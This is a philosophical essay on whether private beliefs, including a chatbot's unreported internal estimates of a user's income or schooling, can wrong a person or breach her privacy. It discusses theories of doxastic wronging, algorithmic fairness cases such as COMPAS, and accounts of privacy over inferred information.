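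Enoch and Spectre could reply that Crawford has found a wrong in the inference, not in the belief. They don't object to saying that a belief wrongs someone because something else does, so the disagreement may be smaller than it sounds. The objections in Crawford's account concern what would happen if people *generally* followed the rule, so Agnes can wrong a man by a hidden belief that has no effect on him, provided that the same way of thinking does damage when many people adopt it.

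### The mind as a free zone

George Sher argues in *A wild west of the mind* (2021) that no thought wrongs anyone or is morally forbidden as long as the person doesn't act on it, however nasty the attitude or biased the belief. According to the Freedom Center's profile *George Sher*, most writers on freedom of mind worry about censorship and thought control, while Sher worries about moral restrictions that people have absorbed and apply to their own thinking.

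Swenson (2023), in *Risky Thoughts*, considers the objection that not every thought is permissible, because some create too high a risk of bad outcomes. Someone who spends every evening nursing a hatred of his neighbours, for example, may one day act on it. The objection is a good one, but it doesn't apply to a belief that will never affect what anyone does. *The Sheriff in Our Minds* (2022) offers an objection that does apply, which is that thoughts can inflict harms the victim never feels.

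Someone can accept that people can be harmed without noticing and still defend freedom of thought. Suppose people's lives go better when they get what they want, whether or not they find out. The keynote speaker presumably wants others not to see her through a stereotype, so the visitor's belief makes her life go slightly worse. But harming people in this way doesn't always wrong them. A man who leaves his partner frustrates one of that partner's deepest wishes, but he is entitled to leave. A duty not to think in stereotypes would need a justification that the people bound by it could accept. On this argument, preventing discrimination doesn't justify such a duty, because discrimination is already wrong and a second duty would be superfluous. The visitor has therefore harmed the speaker slightly without breaching any duty to her.

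The claim that a duty not to hold certain beliefs would be superfluous, given the duty not to act on them, is not very convincing. Drivers have a duty not to run people over, and nobody thinks this makes a duty not to drive drunk superfluous. But this reply, too, covers only beliefs that someone might act on. For other beliefs, the dispute is about whether wanting others to see you as an equal is more like wanting to be loved, which nobody owes you, or wanting strangers to stay out of your bed, which they do owe you.

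### Must the belief be false?

Schroeder argues that beliefs wrong people when they are false and also *diminish* them. To diminish someone is to interpret what they do in a way that makes their contribution seem smaller or worse than it is. A father who wrongly thinks that his daughter lacks what it takes to be an engineer diminishes her, and Schroeder thinks he wrongs her even if he hides the belief well. A flattering belief can also diminish someone. If a woman assumes that her Asian neighbour is good at math because he is Asian, and he isn't, she diminishes him by relying on a stereotype instead of seeing him as an individual.

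Schroeder holds that a belief can wrong someone only if it is false, because the moral reasons against holding it come from the harm a mistake would do. A person with a peanut allergy loses nothing by correctly believing that a sandwich contains almond butter. Schroeder accepts that this view has awkward consequences. If a hiring manager suspects that a young married applicant wants the job only for its maternity benefits, and he happens to be right, his belief does not wrong her.

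Schroeder softens this by distinguishing objective from subjective wrongs. Gretchen knows that Alex is hiding behind one of three closet doors and fires a gun through one, but he happens to be behind another. Even if she did nothing objectively wrong because nobody got hurt, her act was subjectively wrong because she couldn't have known that he was safe. The manager is in a similar position. A false belief of this kind would wrong the applicant, so the manager needs more evidence than he has, and if he is right, it is only by luck.

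Basu is more willing to criticise true beliefs. She says that even if Franklin really had been a staff member, it would still have been racist not to consider that he might be a member of the club. According to Enoch and Spectre, she accepts in some of her work the ambitious view that even a well-supported belief can wrong someone. In one of her examples, a racist hermit finds a photo of a man called Sanjeev in some trash and concludes that he smells of curry. Sanjeev has just cooked one, so the belief is true. The hermit tells nobody and the two men will never meet, yet Basu thinks the hermit fails to relate to Sanjeev as he should. The example is powerful, but Basu tells the reader at the start that the hermit is racist. If the hermit had learned the same fact from Sanjeev's autobiography, the belief would seem harmless, so most of the wrong appears to lie in how he reached it.

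*A Tale of Two Doctrines* adds a reason, unrelated to prejudice, for thinking that a belief can wrong someone. A burglar who reads your love letters does something worse than steal the television, even though everything he learns is true. Basu suggests that forming true beliefs about people may carry its own moral risk, though she is not confident such cases are possible. But the burglar also broke in and opened the letters, so the example doesn't show that knowing what they say would be wrong without the prying.

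Crawford has two objections to Schroeder's condition. First, it seems to miss some wrongs. A wife who is sure that her husband will relapse one day may damage the marriage now, although her prediction is not yet true or false. Second, it seems to count some beliefs that wrong nobody. A colleague who always plays down his share of joint work may lead others to think too little of him. Their belief is false and diminishes him, but he can hardly complain, because he encouraged it.

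### Dana and the travel agent

Suppose Dana phones a travel agent, Martin, and asks him the question she asked the chatbot. He concludes from her remark about shifts that she has a low income, but never acts on the thought. Martin can certainly hold beliefs, but it is less clear whether a language model can.

If Martin is right about Dana's income, she has no complaint on Schroeder's view, because the belief is true. Marušić and White would probably not object either. Dana mentioned her shifts to explain which dates would suit her, and Martin took that into account. Like Alfred with the watch, he also drew a conclusion about what she could afford, but that doesn't by itself show a lack of respect. Basu's burglar case comes closest to supporting a complaint, but Martin didn't pry and only listened to what Dana told him.

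Crawford's test is less favourable to Martin. Martin's rule is that a customer who mentions shifts is poor. Shift workers could object that they would hear about fewer options if every seller followed this rule. Martin could easily do without it, since he can list flights without any opinion about Dana's income. If the shift workers' objection holds, his belief wrongs Dana even though it is true. However, their objection is much milder than the Black club member's, and some customers on tight budgets might prefer an agent who guesses.

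If Dana is a surgeon, the belief is false, but Schroeder also requires it to diminish her. Merely thinking that her job pays badly doesn't do that, because income doesn't measure what someone has contributed. But if Martin assumes that she has never achieved much, he dismisses her years of training, and she has a complaint. It would still be a smaller complaint than the engineer has against her father, since Schroeder expects a stranger's beliefs to matter less. Quanbeck's account adds little here, because thinking someone poor is not blaming her, and although Martin may have settled the question too soon, he had barely considered it.

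Dana's complaint is strongest if Martin thinks she is uneducated. Schroeder would say that this belief wrongs her if it is false, because it diminishes her, but not if she did leave school early. Even then, Martin may be at fault for believing it on such thin evidence. For Marušić and White, more depends on how the belief affects the way he regards her. If she had said that a 40-minute connection was too short, he might have put this down to confusion without checking the timetable. In that case, he regards her much as the father regards Marge, even if the subject never comes up. If he would have taken her point seriously, he has done nothing worse than form an opinion about her schooling.

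Neither Sher nor Enoch and Spectre would say the belief wrongs Dana in any of these versions. But Enoch and Spectre could still criticise Martin for snobbery and for jumping to conclusions, and they allow that an attitude can wrong someone even though a belief can't. On the attention view, Dana has little to complain about if the thought crossed Martin's mind and he went back to the timetable. She has a better complaint if he spent the call listening for more signs of her ignorance, though a travel agent owes his customers far less of this kind of care than a husband owes his wife.

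## Could a language model, or the company that runs it, commit such a wrong?

Even if Martin, the travel agent, wrongs Dana by privately thinking she is uneducated, it doesn't follow that the chatbot wrongs her too. Wronging Dana means breaching a duty owed to her, so someone must have had that duty. The candidates are the language model and the company that runs it.

### Predictive beliefs

Ma and Valton (2023), in *Toward an Ethics of AI Belief*, argue that AI systems may wrong people by what they believe about them. They define a belief as an attitude in which a person or machine takes something to be true, and they hold that a state counts as a belief mainly because of its function. Similarly, a hard drive is a hard drive whether it contains metal platters or silicon chips, because either way it stores information for a computer. On this view, a bank's program believes that a customer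 will default if it is disposed to reason and act as though that were true. Ma and Valton think their argument would lose little if readers preferred to call such states "belief-like".

Ma and Valton concentrate on *predictive beliefs*, such as a 75% chance that a patient has a certain disease. Systems usually derive these from statistics about groups. Ma and Valton call this profiling. Their main example is COMPAS, a program that many American courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. It gave Brisha Borden, a Black woman with four juvenile misdemeanours, a risk score of 8. It gave Vernon Prater, a white man with two armed robberies and an attempted one, a score of 3. If a judge relied on Borden's score and gave her a longer sentence, the sentence would wrong her, and perhaps the judge's belief about her would too. Ma and Valton suggest that the program's prediction may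 have wronged her before any judge saw it.

Ma and Valton borrow Basu and Schroeder's link between wrongs and apologies. If people owe apologies for prejudiced beliefs they never reveal, those beliefs must be wrongs. Ma and Valton concede that this rests on intuition, and their own intuitions differ. One finds it very plausible that the score wronged Borden, but the other does not if nobody ever acted on it or learned of it. In a short summary of the paper, they leave out this disagreement and say it seems intuitive that the score wrongs her either way, just as a security guard wrongs a shopper by privately suspecting them because of their race.

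However, Borden's score is a poor guide to Dana's case because it is an output. COMPAS exists to produce scores for officials, and even an unread score would be stored in a file under Borden's name. Anyone who feels that an unread score wrongs Borden may be responding to the chance that somebody will read it. The chatbot's estimate of Dana's income isn't stored in a file, and nobody designed the chatbot to report it.

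People also dispute whether COMPAS was biased. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness*, the program did not use race as an input, and Black and white people with the same score were equally likely to reoffend. But among people who did not reoffend, Black people were more likely to have received a high score. Computer scientists then showed that an imperfect program can almost never be fair by both measures if the groups reoffend at different rates.

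A prediction is also harder to call false than an estimate of a present fact. If seven in ten people with a certain score reoffend, the score may have been accurate even for the three who did not. Dana's income is a present fact, so Schroeder's requirement that a belief can wrong someone only if it is false is easier to apply to her case than to Borden's.

### What a wrongdoer needs

Most defences of doxastic wronging assume something about the believer as well as the belief. Basu's defence, for instance, depends on a relationship that a belief can damage, such as a marriage. Dana has asked a chatbot one question about flights, and its estimate of her income is not part of any relationship between them. Someone who talks to the same chatbot every evening may feel that they have a relationship with it. Even then, the defence requires a two-sided relationship, and that person's attachment is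 only one side.

For Marušić and White, the wrong is failing to regard someone as a person to reason with. A thermostat doesn't regard anyone that way, but it insults nobody because it couldn't do otherwise. A chatbot is a less clear case. If Dana says that a 40-minute connection is too short, the chatbot can check the timetable or treat her remark as confusion, and these responses resemble respect and disrespect. But they differ in the reply, and Dana gets the same reply as anyone else. At most, she could object to a disposition to dismiss her remarks, and it is doubtful that a disposition amounts to disrespect in a system that may not regard people in any way.

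Answerability is a greater obstacle. *How can beliefs wrong* describes a believer as someone who answers for herself whether something is true. We can therefore ask Martin why he holds a belief, and he can defend it, give it up or apologise. If Dana accused the chatbot of taking her for a poor woman, it would probably apologise too. But it might write the same apology if its activations had contained no such estimate, so she could not learn from the apology whether it had made one. This weakens Ma and Valton's argument in particular, because if wrongs and apologies go together, it is doubtful that a system that cannot apologise sincerely can wrong anyone.

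*Bearing the Moral Weight* (2026) argues that when someone's life or liberty is at stake, respect for human dignity requires a moral agent to own the decision, even if a machine would have decided correctly. On this view, a machine's inability to answer for a decision is a reason for someone else to answer for it. That may be a reason to hold a court responsible for Borden's sentence, but if an estimate isn't used to decide anything about Dana's flights, there is no decision for anyone to own.

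Ma and Valton are more optimistic that machines can control their beliefs. Some philosophers excuse stereotyped beliefs because people can't choose what they believe, or because human time and memory are limited. Ma and Valton reply that both excuses may apply less to machines, since a program can delete stored information, which people can't do at will, and can process far more evidence. Future systems might therefore be more responsible for their beliefs than people are. For now, though, Ma and Valton think responsibility generally lies with the designers or the companies that use the systems.

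That is where it belongs in Dana's case. Engineers can retrain a language model or edit its activations, but the model has no separate step in which it considers whether to estimate her income. It processes her sentence about swapping shifts and produces the estimate in the same calculation.

Ma and Valton also extend moral encroachment, the idea that higher stakes require more evidence, to AI systems. A medical program, for instance, should require more tests before relying on a 75% chance of prostate cancer than on a 75% chance of flu. Similarly, the chatbot would get more evidence by asking Dana what she earns, but many people would mind the question more than the guess.

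The defences that apply best to a machine depend on what a belief represents or how the believer reached it. If the chatbot marks Dana as uneducated and she isn't, the estimate is false and belittles her, as Schroeder's account requires. But his account also requires a believer who could have withheld the belief. Crawford's test concerns the rule behind an inference and what would happen if people generally followed it. A popular language model comes close to applying a rule that generally, because the same weights process the messages of every shift worker who uses it. Yet shift workers can object to the rule only if it leads to worse treatment for some of them. And since Crawford's test is whether people can justify themselves to one another, the company has to provide the justification.

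Philosophers of discrimination have faced the same problem. *Fairness in Machine Learning* (2017) explains that some of them think discrimination is wrong because of the decision-maker's hostility towards one group or preference for another. Such accounts don't transfer naturally to algorithms. One response is to conclude that algorithms do not wrongfully discriminate, even if they are objectionable in other ways. Another is to look for an account that doesn't depend on anyone's state of mind. The second response is harder for defenders of doxastic wronging, because their theory is about a state of mind.

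### A belief that no employee holds

A company can owe duties, apologise and change its products, so it meets conditions that the model does not. But it is unclear whether the company believes anything about Dana, because the estimate exists only briefly on its computers and no employee ever learns of it.

Employees' ignorance of what a model infers about a user does not show that the company has no opinion of that user. Symons and Alvarado (2022), in *Epistemic Injustice and Data Science Technologies*, note that the workings of such systems can be inaccessible even to people at the companies that make them. If a bank's program had refused loans for years on grounds that nobody there understood, it would be strange for the bank to say that it had no opinion of the applicants it had turned down. If ignorance were a sufficient excuse, a company could avoid having opinions about its customers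 by automating every decision.

But unlike the bank's program, which determines how the bank treats people, the estimate about Dana determines nothing about how the company treats her. The billing department does not give her a discount, the marketing department does not send her advertisements for loans, and if someone asked the company what she earns, nobody there could say without running a probe or guessing from her messages. At most, one product is disposed to treat her as poor in one conversation, which is weak grounds for saying that the company believes she is poor.

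The case becomes weaker if Dana runs an open model such as Llama on her own laptop. Her message never reaches the company that trained the model, and the activations exist only on her laptop. If the estimate were the company's belief, the company would have beliefs about people it had never dealt with, stored on those people's own computers. Yet any objection Dana had to being ranked by the model would be much the same, so it can't depend on the company holding the belief.

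Since at least 2024, researchers have published evidence that language models form readable estimates of users' traits. An employee who has read this evidence has reason to think that the company's chatbot forms such estimates, even without knowing of any about Dana. An accusation of negligence, meaning a failure to take reasonable care, is therefore plausible if the company released the chatbot without checking whether estimates of income change the advice people get. However, negligence normally involves a risk of harm, and there is no such risk in the hardest version of Dana's case.

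Disrespect requires an attitude, though not a risk of harm. Babic and Johnson King (2023), in *Algorithmic fairness and resentment*, offer a way to identify such an attitude. They draw on Strawson's idea that resentment is a response to someone's failure to show the goodwill we demand of each other. In their view, fairness depends on how much a decision-maker cares about people from different groups relative to one another, not on the outcomes those groups receive. This concern shows in the decision-maker's *decision thresholds*, meaning how probable something must be before they act on it.

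Suppose a travel company wants its chatbot to hide expensive direct flights from people who can't afford them. It can make two mistakes: hiding a flight from someone who would have bought it, or showing it to someone who can't pay. If the company wants to keep the expected cost of its mistakes as low as possible, it should hide the flight when the probability that the customer is poor is greater than:

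cost of hiding wrongly / (cost of hiding wrongly + cost of showing wrongly)

For customers who write like lawyers, the company treats wrongly hiding a flight as four times as bad as wrongly showing one, so the threshold for hiding it is 80%. For customers who mention shifts, it treats the two mistakes as equally bad, so the threshold is 50%. If the chatbot puts the chance that a customer is poor at 70%, the lawyer sees the direct flight and Dana doesn't. Dana could reasonably resent the company for caring less about mistakes that affect people like her.

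In Dana's actual case, the chatbot hides nothing from anyone, however poor it takes them to be, so there are no flight thresholds to compare. There might still be unequal thresholds for apartments or loans. Babic and Johnson King put concern before outcomes, so their view suggests that a company with such thresholds would be treating Dana's group unfairly even if she never asked about an apartment or a loan. But her complaint would be mainly about the company's priorities and only in small part about an estimate of her income.

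In most language models, the thresholds emerged from training without anyone choosing them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Babic and Johnson King look for unequal concern by comparing the ratio of false positives to false negatives in each group, and they treat a difference as initial evidence of unfairness. If a company had never measured these errors, a difference would show little about its attitudes, though not measuring them might be negligent. If the company had measured them, found that they fell mostly on shift workers and decided that this didn't matter, it would be fair to call that disrespect.

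### An injury without a culprit

Perhaps Dana could be wronged even if nobody wronged her. This makes little sense if a wrong is a breach of duty, since someone must have had the duty. But a person can be injured by someone who is not to blame. Symons and Alvarado recount Miranda Fricker's example of a liar who convinces a listener that an honest person is not credible. The listener may be blameless but still gives the honest person too little credit.

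Fricker (2007) uses the term "testimonial injustice" for cases in which a hearer gives a speaker too little credibility because of prejudice. Symons and Alvarado argue that being wrongly downgraded as a source of knowledge is a harm in itself, even to someone who is otherwise better off. Their example is Chris, a Black pupil at a mostly white school in the television series *Everybody Hates Chris*. A teacher gives him extra help because she assumes that he is less capable than his classmates and that he doesn't know his father. She applies for a scholarship for him that is meant for children of single parents who rent their homes. When he tells her that his parents live together and own their home, she replies, "Sure you do."

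If this is right, getting a good list of flights doesn't by itself rule out a complaint from Dana. The demeaning estimate that she is uneducated also looks like the kind of downgrade Symons and Alvarado describe. But the teacher in their example refuses to believe Chris, and in their other examples people also rely on a judgement or score. A parole board denied release to a prisoner, Glenn Rodriguez, because of his COMPAS score, despite his excellent record. He compared his answers with other prisoners' and worked out which question had probably raised his score, but the board's decision stood. In an imaginary example, a university dean trusts ranking software over the head of the art history department. Symons and Alvarado even remark that people whose contributions are ignored out of chauvinism are probably angry mainly about being devalued, not simply about the chauvinist beliefs.

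*Testimonial injustice in medical machine learning* (Pozzi, 2023) describes a patient, Kathryn, whom software scored as likely to misuse opioids. A hospital discharged her while she was still unwell, and pharmacies refused to serve her. She knew she had never misused drugs, but her word counted for less than the score. Pozzi traces the injustice to clinicians' use of the scores to judge whom to trust. If no clinician had looked at Kathryn's score, nobody would have disbelieved her because of it.

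Hummel (2026), in *Privilege Under Review*, sets a stricter condition for testimonial injustice, which is that prejudice must be shown to have caused people to give someone too little credit. Doctors who simply trust computers too much may be making a different mistake, and doubting someone's word is sometimes justified. Hummel also quotes Fricker's account of prejudice, which involves resisting counterevidence because of some emotional investment. On this account, it is hard to call the chatbot a prejudiced hearer. Researchers could test whether it resists counterevidence, but it is much less clear that it has an emotional investment in anything.

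Engineers have a broader category, *representational harm*. *The Generative AI Ethics Playbook* (Smith, Deng and colleagues, 2025) uses the term for assumptions about social groups that can reproduce unjust hierarchies. It defines stereotyping and demeaning people in terms of a system's outputs, so neither covers Dana. It also includes denying people the opportunity to identify themselves, which happens when a system classifies people automatically and does not let them correct the result. This definition does not mention outputs, so read literally, it covers Dana, whose income the model has estimated without telling her.

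Their example is a model that Stanford researchers trained to guess people's sexual orientation from photographs of their faces. Smith and colleagues list serious dangers, including that families throw young people out and that some countries treat homosexuality as a crime. But these dangers arise when someone learns of the label. If no one does, the injury must be that another description has replaced the person's own. Nothing has replaced Dana's description of herself, because she hasn't given one and the chatbot would let her give one.

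She would have a better case if she had said she was a surgeon and the model still represented her as poor, because it would have failed to update its estimate after receiving her own account. Neplenbroek and colleagues found something similar when probes contradicted users' stated gender, though the probes may only have been detecting words about hobbies. Even so, nobody would think less of her as a source of knowledge. A chatbot that ignored what she had told it would be defective, and she would naturally complain to its maker.

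### The wrong in the design

Suppose a hotel gives every room a lock that any guest's key can open, and doesn't tell anyone. Dana stays there for a week and nobody enters her room. She still has a complaint, because the hotel owed her a room that strangers couldn't walk into. It doesn't matter that the lock has no beliefs, or that the manager never knew she was there.

The design-based account treats the chatbot in the same way. A company chose to build a product that makes estimates about its users, and released it without finding out what the estimates do or telling users about them. The company could have acted otherwise, and it can answer for its decision. The account also covers the model on Dana's laptop, just as a manufacturer is responsible for a faulty heater in someone else's house. The duty is owed to particular people, the product's users, unlike a duty to conserve resources for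 people who do not yet exist.

Crawford's test supports the account. The company's rule would be that a business may release such a system without checking the effects of its estimates. Shift workers could object that they might get worse advice without being able to notice. The company could object to the cost of testing, but this objection seems weaker if the product has many users. The philosophers Seth Lazar and Jake Stone suggest a standard that the company could apply before anyone used the model. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they consider a model unfair if it is less accurate for disadvantaged groups and its makers could improve it without unreasonably worsening its predictions for others.

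The main difficulty is that the account seems to require a risk that the inference will affect the model's output. Dana can complain about the lock because somebody might have come in. If her room were the only one in the building and no other key existed, a lock that any guest's key could open would not put her at risk. Likewise, if the model's estimate of her income could never affect its output, the company has not put her at risk by letting the model form that estimate.

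A defender can reply that no finite set of tests could establish this, so some risk always remains on the available evidence, and Dana bears it. That is true, but the risk may be tiny. The reply also implies, awkwardly, that the company would have done what it owed users if it tested its chatbot thoroughly and found no effect on any question they are likely to ask. Dana would then have no complaint, even though the chatbot still marked her as uneducated, because on this version of the account the estimate matters only for the risk it creates.

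The account could appeal to disrespect instead of risk. Suppose a company's founders have their chatbot grade every user's intelligence and erase the grade a second later. Nobody can ever see the grades, and they affect nothing. The founders simply like the idea of users being graded. Users who found out could reasonably feel insulted, but by the founders, who wanted people graded. Ordinary language models probably form their estimates because the estimates help them predict text, and their makers may have no wish to rank anybody.

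In an intermediate case, a company knows that its model ranks users, has good evidence that the rankings affect nothing, and leaves them in place because removing them would be expensive. Whether that is disrespectful depends on whether people are owed freedom from silent ranking. Anyone who thinks that Martin wrongs Dana by privately looking down on her will be inclined to say they are. Enoch and Spectre could say that the company has done nothing to its users.

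## Is it a breach of privacy to infer a private fact that nobody learns?

Suppose the chatbot's estimate is right, and Dana has a low income that she prefers not to discuss. She can't complain that anyone has misjudged her, and earning little isn't demeaning. She might still say that her income is her own business. This complaint doesn't depend on a false or insulting belief, so it could cover the accurate inferences that most theories of doxastic wronging don't count as wrongs. The difficulty is that nobody has found out what she earns.

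### Control and access

*Inferences and the Right to Privacy* (Mainz 2022) describes two main accounts of the right to privacy. *Control* theorists think others violate a person's right when they take away her control over her personal information or over who can access it. *Access* theorists often add that someone must access the information. If a thief steals Dana's diary and never opens it, she has lost control of its contents, but nobody has accessed them.

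Judith Jarvis Thomson raised an objection to control accounts in 1975. Suppose your neighbour invents an X-ray device that can see through walls. You have lost control over whether he can look at you, because closing the door no longer stops him. But Thomson argues that he doesn't violate your right to privacy until he points the device at your house. Access accounts have the opposite problem. In *Why the NSA didn’t diminish your privacy*, Munch imagines a man who hides a camera in someone's home and never watches the recording. He seems to violate the owner's right to privacy even though he learns nothing.

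Andrei Marmor, who defends a version of the control account, thinks everyone is entitled to a reasonable measure of control over which sides of themselves they show to whom. Dana presented herself as a customer who wanted a flight, and if nobody learns the estimate, everyone still sees her that way.

Dana has a better case if the right includes control over what others can work out from her words. Solow-Niederman argues in *Information Privacy and the Inference Economy* (2022) that machine learning undermines this control, because harmless-looking data can reveal so much that people can't tell what to protect. Dana could choose whether to mention her shifts, but she couldn't foresee what a model would make of them. However, if this lack of control violates her right, the violation began when the company acquired a capable model, before she had typed a word, which is like saying that the neighbour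 violates your right by inventing the device.

### Giving something away by accident

In 2014 the Samaritans, a charity that runs a suicide-prevention helpline in the UK and Ireland, launched an app called Radar. It alerted users when someone they followed on Twitter posted something that suggested distress or suicidal thoughts. It did not tell the people it monitored or ask for their consent. The charity said privacy was not an issue because the tweets were public. Within a couple of days people were petitioning against the app as a breach of privacy, and nine days after the launch the charity took it offline for good.

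In *Privacy Rights and Public Information*, Rumbold and Wilson (2018) think the charity had adopted a view like Thomson's. She held that if you absent-mindedly leave a private picture where visitors would have trouble avoiding it, you waive your right that they not look. By the same logic, you would also waive your right over anything they can infer from it.

Rumbold and Wilson reply that people can only waive a right on purpose. But people can accidentally make it impossible for others to respect the right fully. If your neighbours argue loudly with the windows open, you can't help hearing that they are arguing, but you can avoid listening for the details. So the right still covers facts that people didn't know they were revealing and would have wanted to keep private.

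Rumbold and Wilson's main example is Annabel, a famous actress who keeps a rare disorder secret. She publishes her DNA to support medical research, not knowing that a specialist could detect the disorder from it. A researcher does so and tells the newspapers. He clearly seems to wrong her, but the publicity alone might explain that. In their next example, which involves no publicity, Annabel tells Sherlock Holmes some stories at a party, and he deduces from them that she has the disorder. Rumbold and Wilson accept that Holmes infringes her right to privacy by making any effort to deduce this, even if he never tells anyone.

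They limit this conclusion in several ways. People often can't help drawing an inference, and then they have no duty to avoid it. Someone who tastes a friend's coq au vin may know at once that the friend did not, as he had claimed, spend the summer training as a chef. The duty also applies only where there is reason to think the person wanted to keep the fact private. Researchers may therefore search tweets for signs of flu, which few people mind others knowing about, but not for signs of suicidal thoughts. Infringing the right can also be justified, as when you tell your family that your sister has lost her job so that they can support her.

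Rumbold and Wilson also exclude judgements of character, such as whether someone is wise or modest, from the right to privacy, because these are for other people to make. The right could cover facts about Dana such as her income and schooling. If the model judged her foolish, she would need to base any complaint on something other than this right.

### Inferences from what one may know

Mainz defends the opposite view, which he calls the Inference Principle. Under this principle, anyone who has obtained information legitimately can infer anything from it without violating anyone's right to privacy. In one of his examples, Smith tells Tom, a doctor, that he is on dialysis at home, and Tom infers that Smith's kidneys have failed. Smith doesn't realise that he has revealed this.

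In another example, Jones tells his neighbour Tim technical details about his pickup truck. Tim, a data scientist, trains a model on public data about cars and voting. The model calculates from the truck that Jones very probably votes Republican, which Jones had wanted to keep to himself. Mainz thinks that neither Tom nor Tim has violated anyone's right to privacy.

Mainz's argument resembles Robert Nozick's theory of justice, in which a distribution of goods is just if it arose from a just starting point by just steps. If Tom obtained each piece of information legitimately and reasoned correctly, it is hard to see where a violation could have occurred. But this assumes that drawing the inference is legitimate, which Rumbold and Wilson deny. To support the assumption, Mainz cites Thomson's claim that nobody violates a man's right to privacy "by simply knowing something about him". He adds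 that even people who believe that thoughts can violate rights need not object to Tim, because the computer made the inference.

Mainz also criticises Rumbold and Wilson's view. On some theories, consent is an act of communication, so people can consent without meaning to if their behaviour conveys consent. If those theories are right, people can waive rights by accident after all. Mainz then supposes that Tim already knows what pickup trucks reveal and knows that he can't help drawing the conclusion. On Rumbold and Wilson's view, Tim would have some duty to look away when Jones drives home, and to put his fingers in his ears when Jones talks about the truck.

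That consequence is absurd only if the duty is strong. Rumbold and Wilson allow that a duty can lapse when it becomes unreasonably burdensome, and they think other considerations can often outweigh privacy rights. Mainz expects this answer and objects that if privacy is important enough to forbid private deductions, it can't give way so easily. But a duty can apply widely and still be weak. For example, people have a slight duty not to stare at strangers on a train, but they don't have to avoid seeing them.

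The Inference Principle does not protect everyone who draws an inference. Suppose Tom had asked about the dialysis to learn about Smith's kidneys, knowing that Smith didn't see the connection and wouldn't want him to know. Mainz suggests that Tom would then have obtained the information by deception, so the principle would not apply. The same might be true of a company that offered free travel advice to find out what its customers earn.

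### An X-ray and a good guess

Munch (2021), in *Don’t Look*, compares two ways of finding out something private. One is to X-ray a person's safe, which most philosophers would call a violation. The other is to predict the private fact from statistics, using an argument like this:

1. Most people who swap shifts have low incomes.
2. Dana swaps shifts.
3. So Dana probably has a low income.

Such an argument can justify high confidence, but it may never justify outright belief. Munch argues that this difference doesn't excuse the prediction, because the usual objections to privacy violations can apply to confident guesses too. One is the fear of misuse. An employer who is 90% sure that an applicant is ill can reject her as easily as one who has read her medical file. Munch uses the term *credal privacy* for privacy that concerns how confident others are about someone's private affairs. The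 term suits language models because researchers usually read probabilities from their activations.

Mainz replies briefly that the X-ray is objectionable because of how the evidence was obtained, whereas someone who makes a statistical guess may have obtained all the evidence legitimately. The disagreement is partly about what the right to privacy is for. The right should cover accurate guesses if it exists to prevent consequences such as misuse, but Mainz has the better argument if it only governs how people gather evidence.

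Munch goes further and argues that privacy rights sometimes require people to stop wondering about a private question and suspend judgement. On this view, some private thoughts would themselves violate privacy. The argument assumes that people have some direct control over what they believe, which Munch admits is controversial. The fear of misuse also gives little support to such a duty when misuse is impossible, so if the estimate of Dana's income could never affect anything, she would need some other reason to object to it.

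### When only a machine has looked

In 2013 Edward Snowden revealed that the US National Security Agency was collecting internet and phone data on a vast scale. Nobody looked at most of it. The philosopher Kevin Macnish concluded that, for the most part, the agency had not violated the privacy rights of the people whose data it collected, though it may have acted wrongly in some other way. By this reasoning, Dana has lost no privacy if no person reads the model's activations.

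Kerr (2019), in *Schrödinger’s Robot*, says the received view in law is that no privacy is lost without human awareness. Véliz (2017), in *On privacy*, similarly argues that people can't lose privacy to algorithms, and that algorithms can't violate the right to privacy, because algorithms are neither our peers nor moral agents responsible for what they do. She says this is true of algorithms "currently", so her argument might not apply to a machine that was more like a person.

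Kerr rejects the received view. He starts from the idea that people lose privacy when someone else gains knowledge of them, and argues that a machine can gain such knowledge too. Robots that navigate their surroundings already form reliable beliefs without being conscious, and machines can act on such beliefs in ways that affect people's opportunities. He claims only that machines can *diminish* privacy, and mostly leaves aside when they would violate a right.

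Even on Kerr's view, it is doubtful that Dana has lost privacy. The guess is based on one remark about shifts, so it may be right only by luck, and models identified most traits poorly in the studies of real users described earlier. Kerr also thinks machine beliefs matter for privacy because machines can act on them. The estimate of Dana's income would meet that condition if it could affect a later answer about a loan, but not if it could never affect anything.

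Some philosophers think that exposing someone's private information can violate her right to privacy, even if nobody looks. Björn Lundgren argues that creating a serious risk that she will lose her privacy is enough to violate the right. In *Why the NSA didn't diminish your privacy*, Munch objects that someone can violate the right even when the risk is tiny. In Munch's example, Shoshana reads Linda's diary but reasons so badly that she is almost certain to learn nothing true. She still seems to violate Linda's right.

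In a 2024 book, Véliz says that the right to privacy protects *robust* privacy. On her view, someone violates the right by getting into a position to invade another person's privacy, intending to do so now, later or if circumstances change. This explains what is wrong with the hidden camera. Munch objects that the view also implies that a woman violates someone's right if she buys an X-ray device to spy on them but never uses it, though buying the device doesn't seem to violate anyone's right.

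The estimate itself matters little on either view, because nearly all the risk that someone will learn Dana's income comes from the chat log. On Véliz's view, the company may already be violating her right if it keeps the log in order to profile its customers one day, but that would be true even if the model had formed no estimate while answering her.

Munch proposes that every violation of the right to privacy involves *inquiry*, which means wanting the answer to a question and taking steps towards it. The man with the hidden camera has begun an inquiry, even if he never finishes it, whereas the woman who bought the X-ray device has only acquired the means to start one. An inquiry can include drawing inferences, as when Holmes puts Annabel's stories together, but the guest who tastes the coq au vin is not inquiring.

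A chatbot calculating its next word probably isn't trying to find out what Dana earns, and neither is anyone at the company. But people can violate privacy inadvertently. Munch discusses Marmor's example of a man who plays with an X-ray machine and carelessly points it at the wall of a woman's house. To cover such cases, Munch extends the account to acts that *could* form part of an inquiry. Running a model that estimates people's incomes might count, especially if the company knows the model does this. Even then, Dana would have to explain why this inquiry was wrong, because Munch doesn't claim that every inquiry violates a right.

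The hidden camera, the diary and PRISM all involve gathering evidence that people had not offered. Dana typed her remark about shifts herself to get a useful answer, and the chatbot had to process it to give her one. If the chatbot violated her right, it must have done so by the inference alone. The cases in which nobody learns anything do little to show that an inference alone can violate that right.

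### Predictions from other people's data

If the model associates swapping shifts with low pay, it learned this from text that other people wrote. Mühlhoff (2023) defines a violation of *predictive privacy* as using many other people's data to predict personal information about someone without her knowledge and against her will. The definition doesn't require anyone to read the prediction, so it seems to cover Dana if she would object to the estimate.

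Mühlhoff's larger concern is *prediction power*, the advantage platform companies have over the rest of society because they can make such predictions. In an earlier paper, Mühlhoff (2022) argues that affected groups, and the community as a whole, should be able to exercise rights such as access and deletion against companies. On this view, the company's ability to produce an estimate for almost anybody matters more than whether anyone reads the one about Dana.

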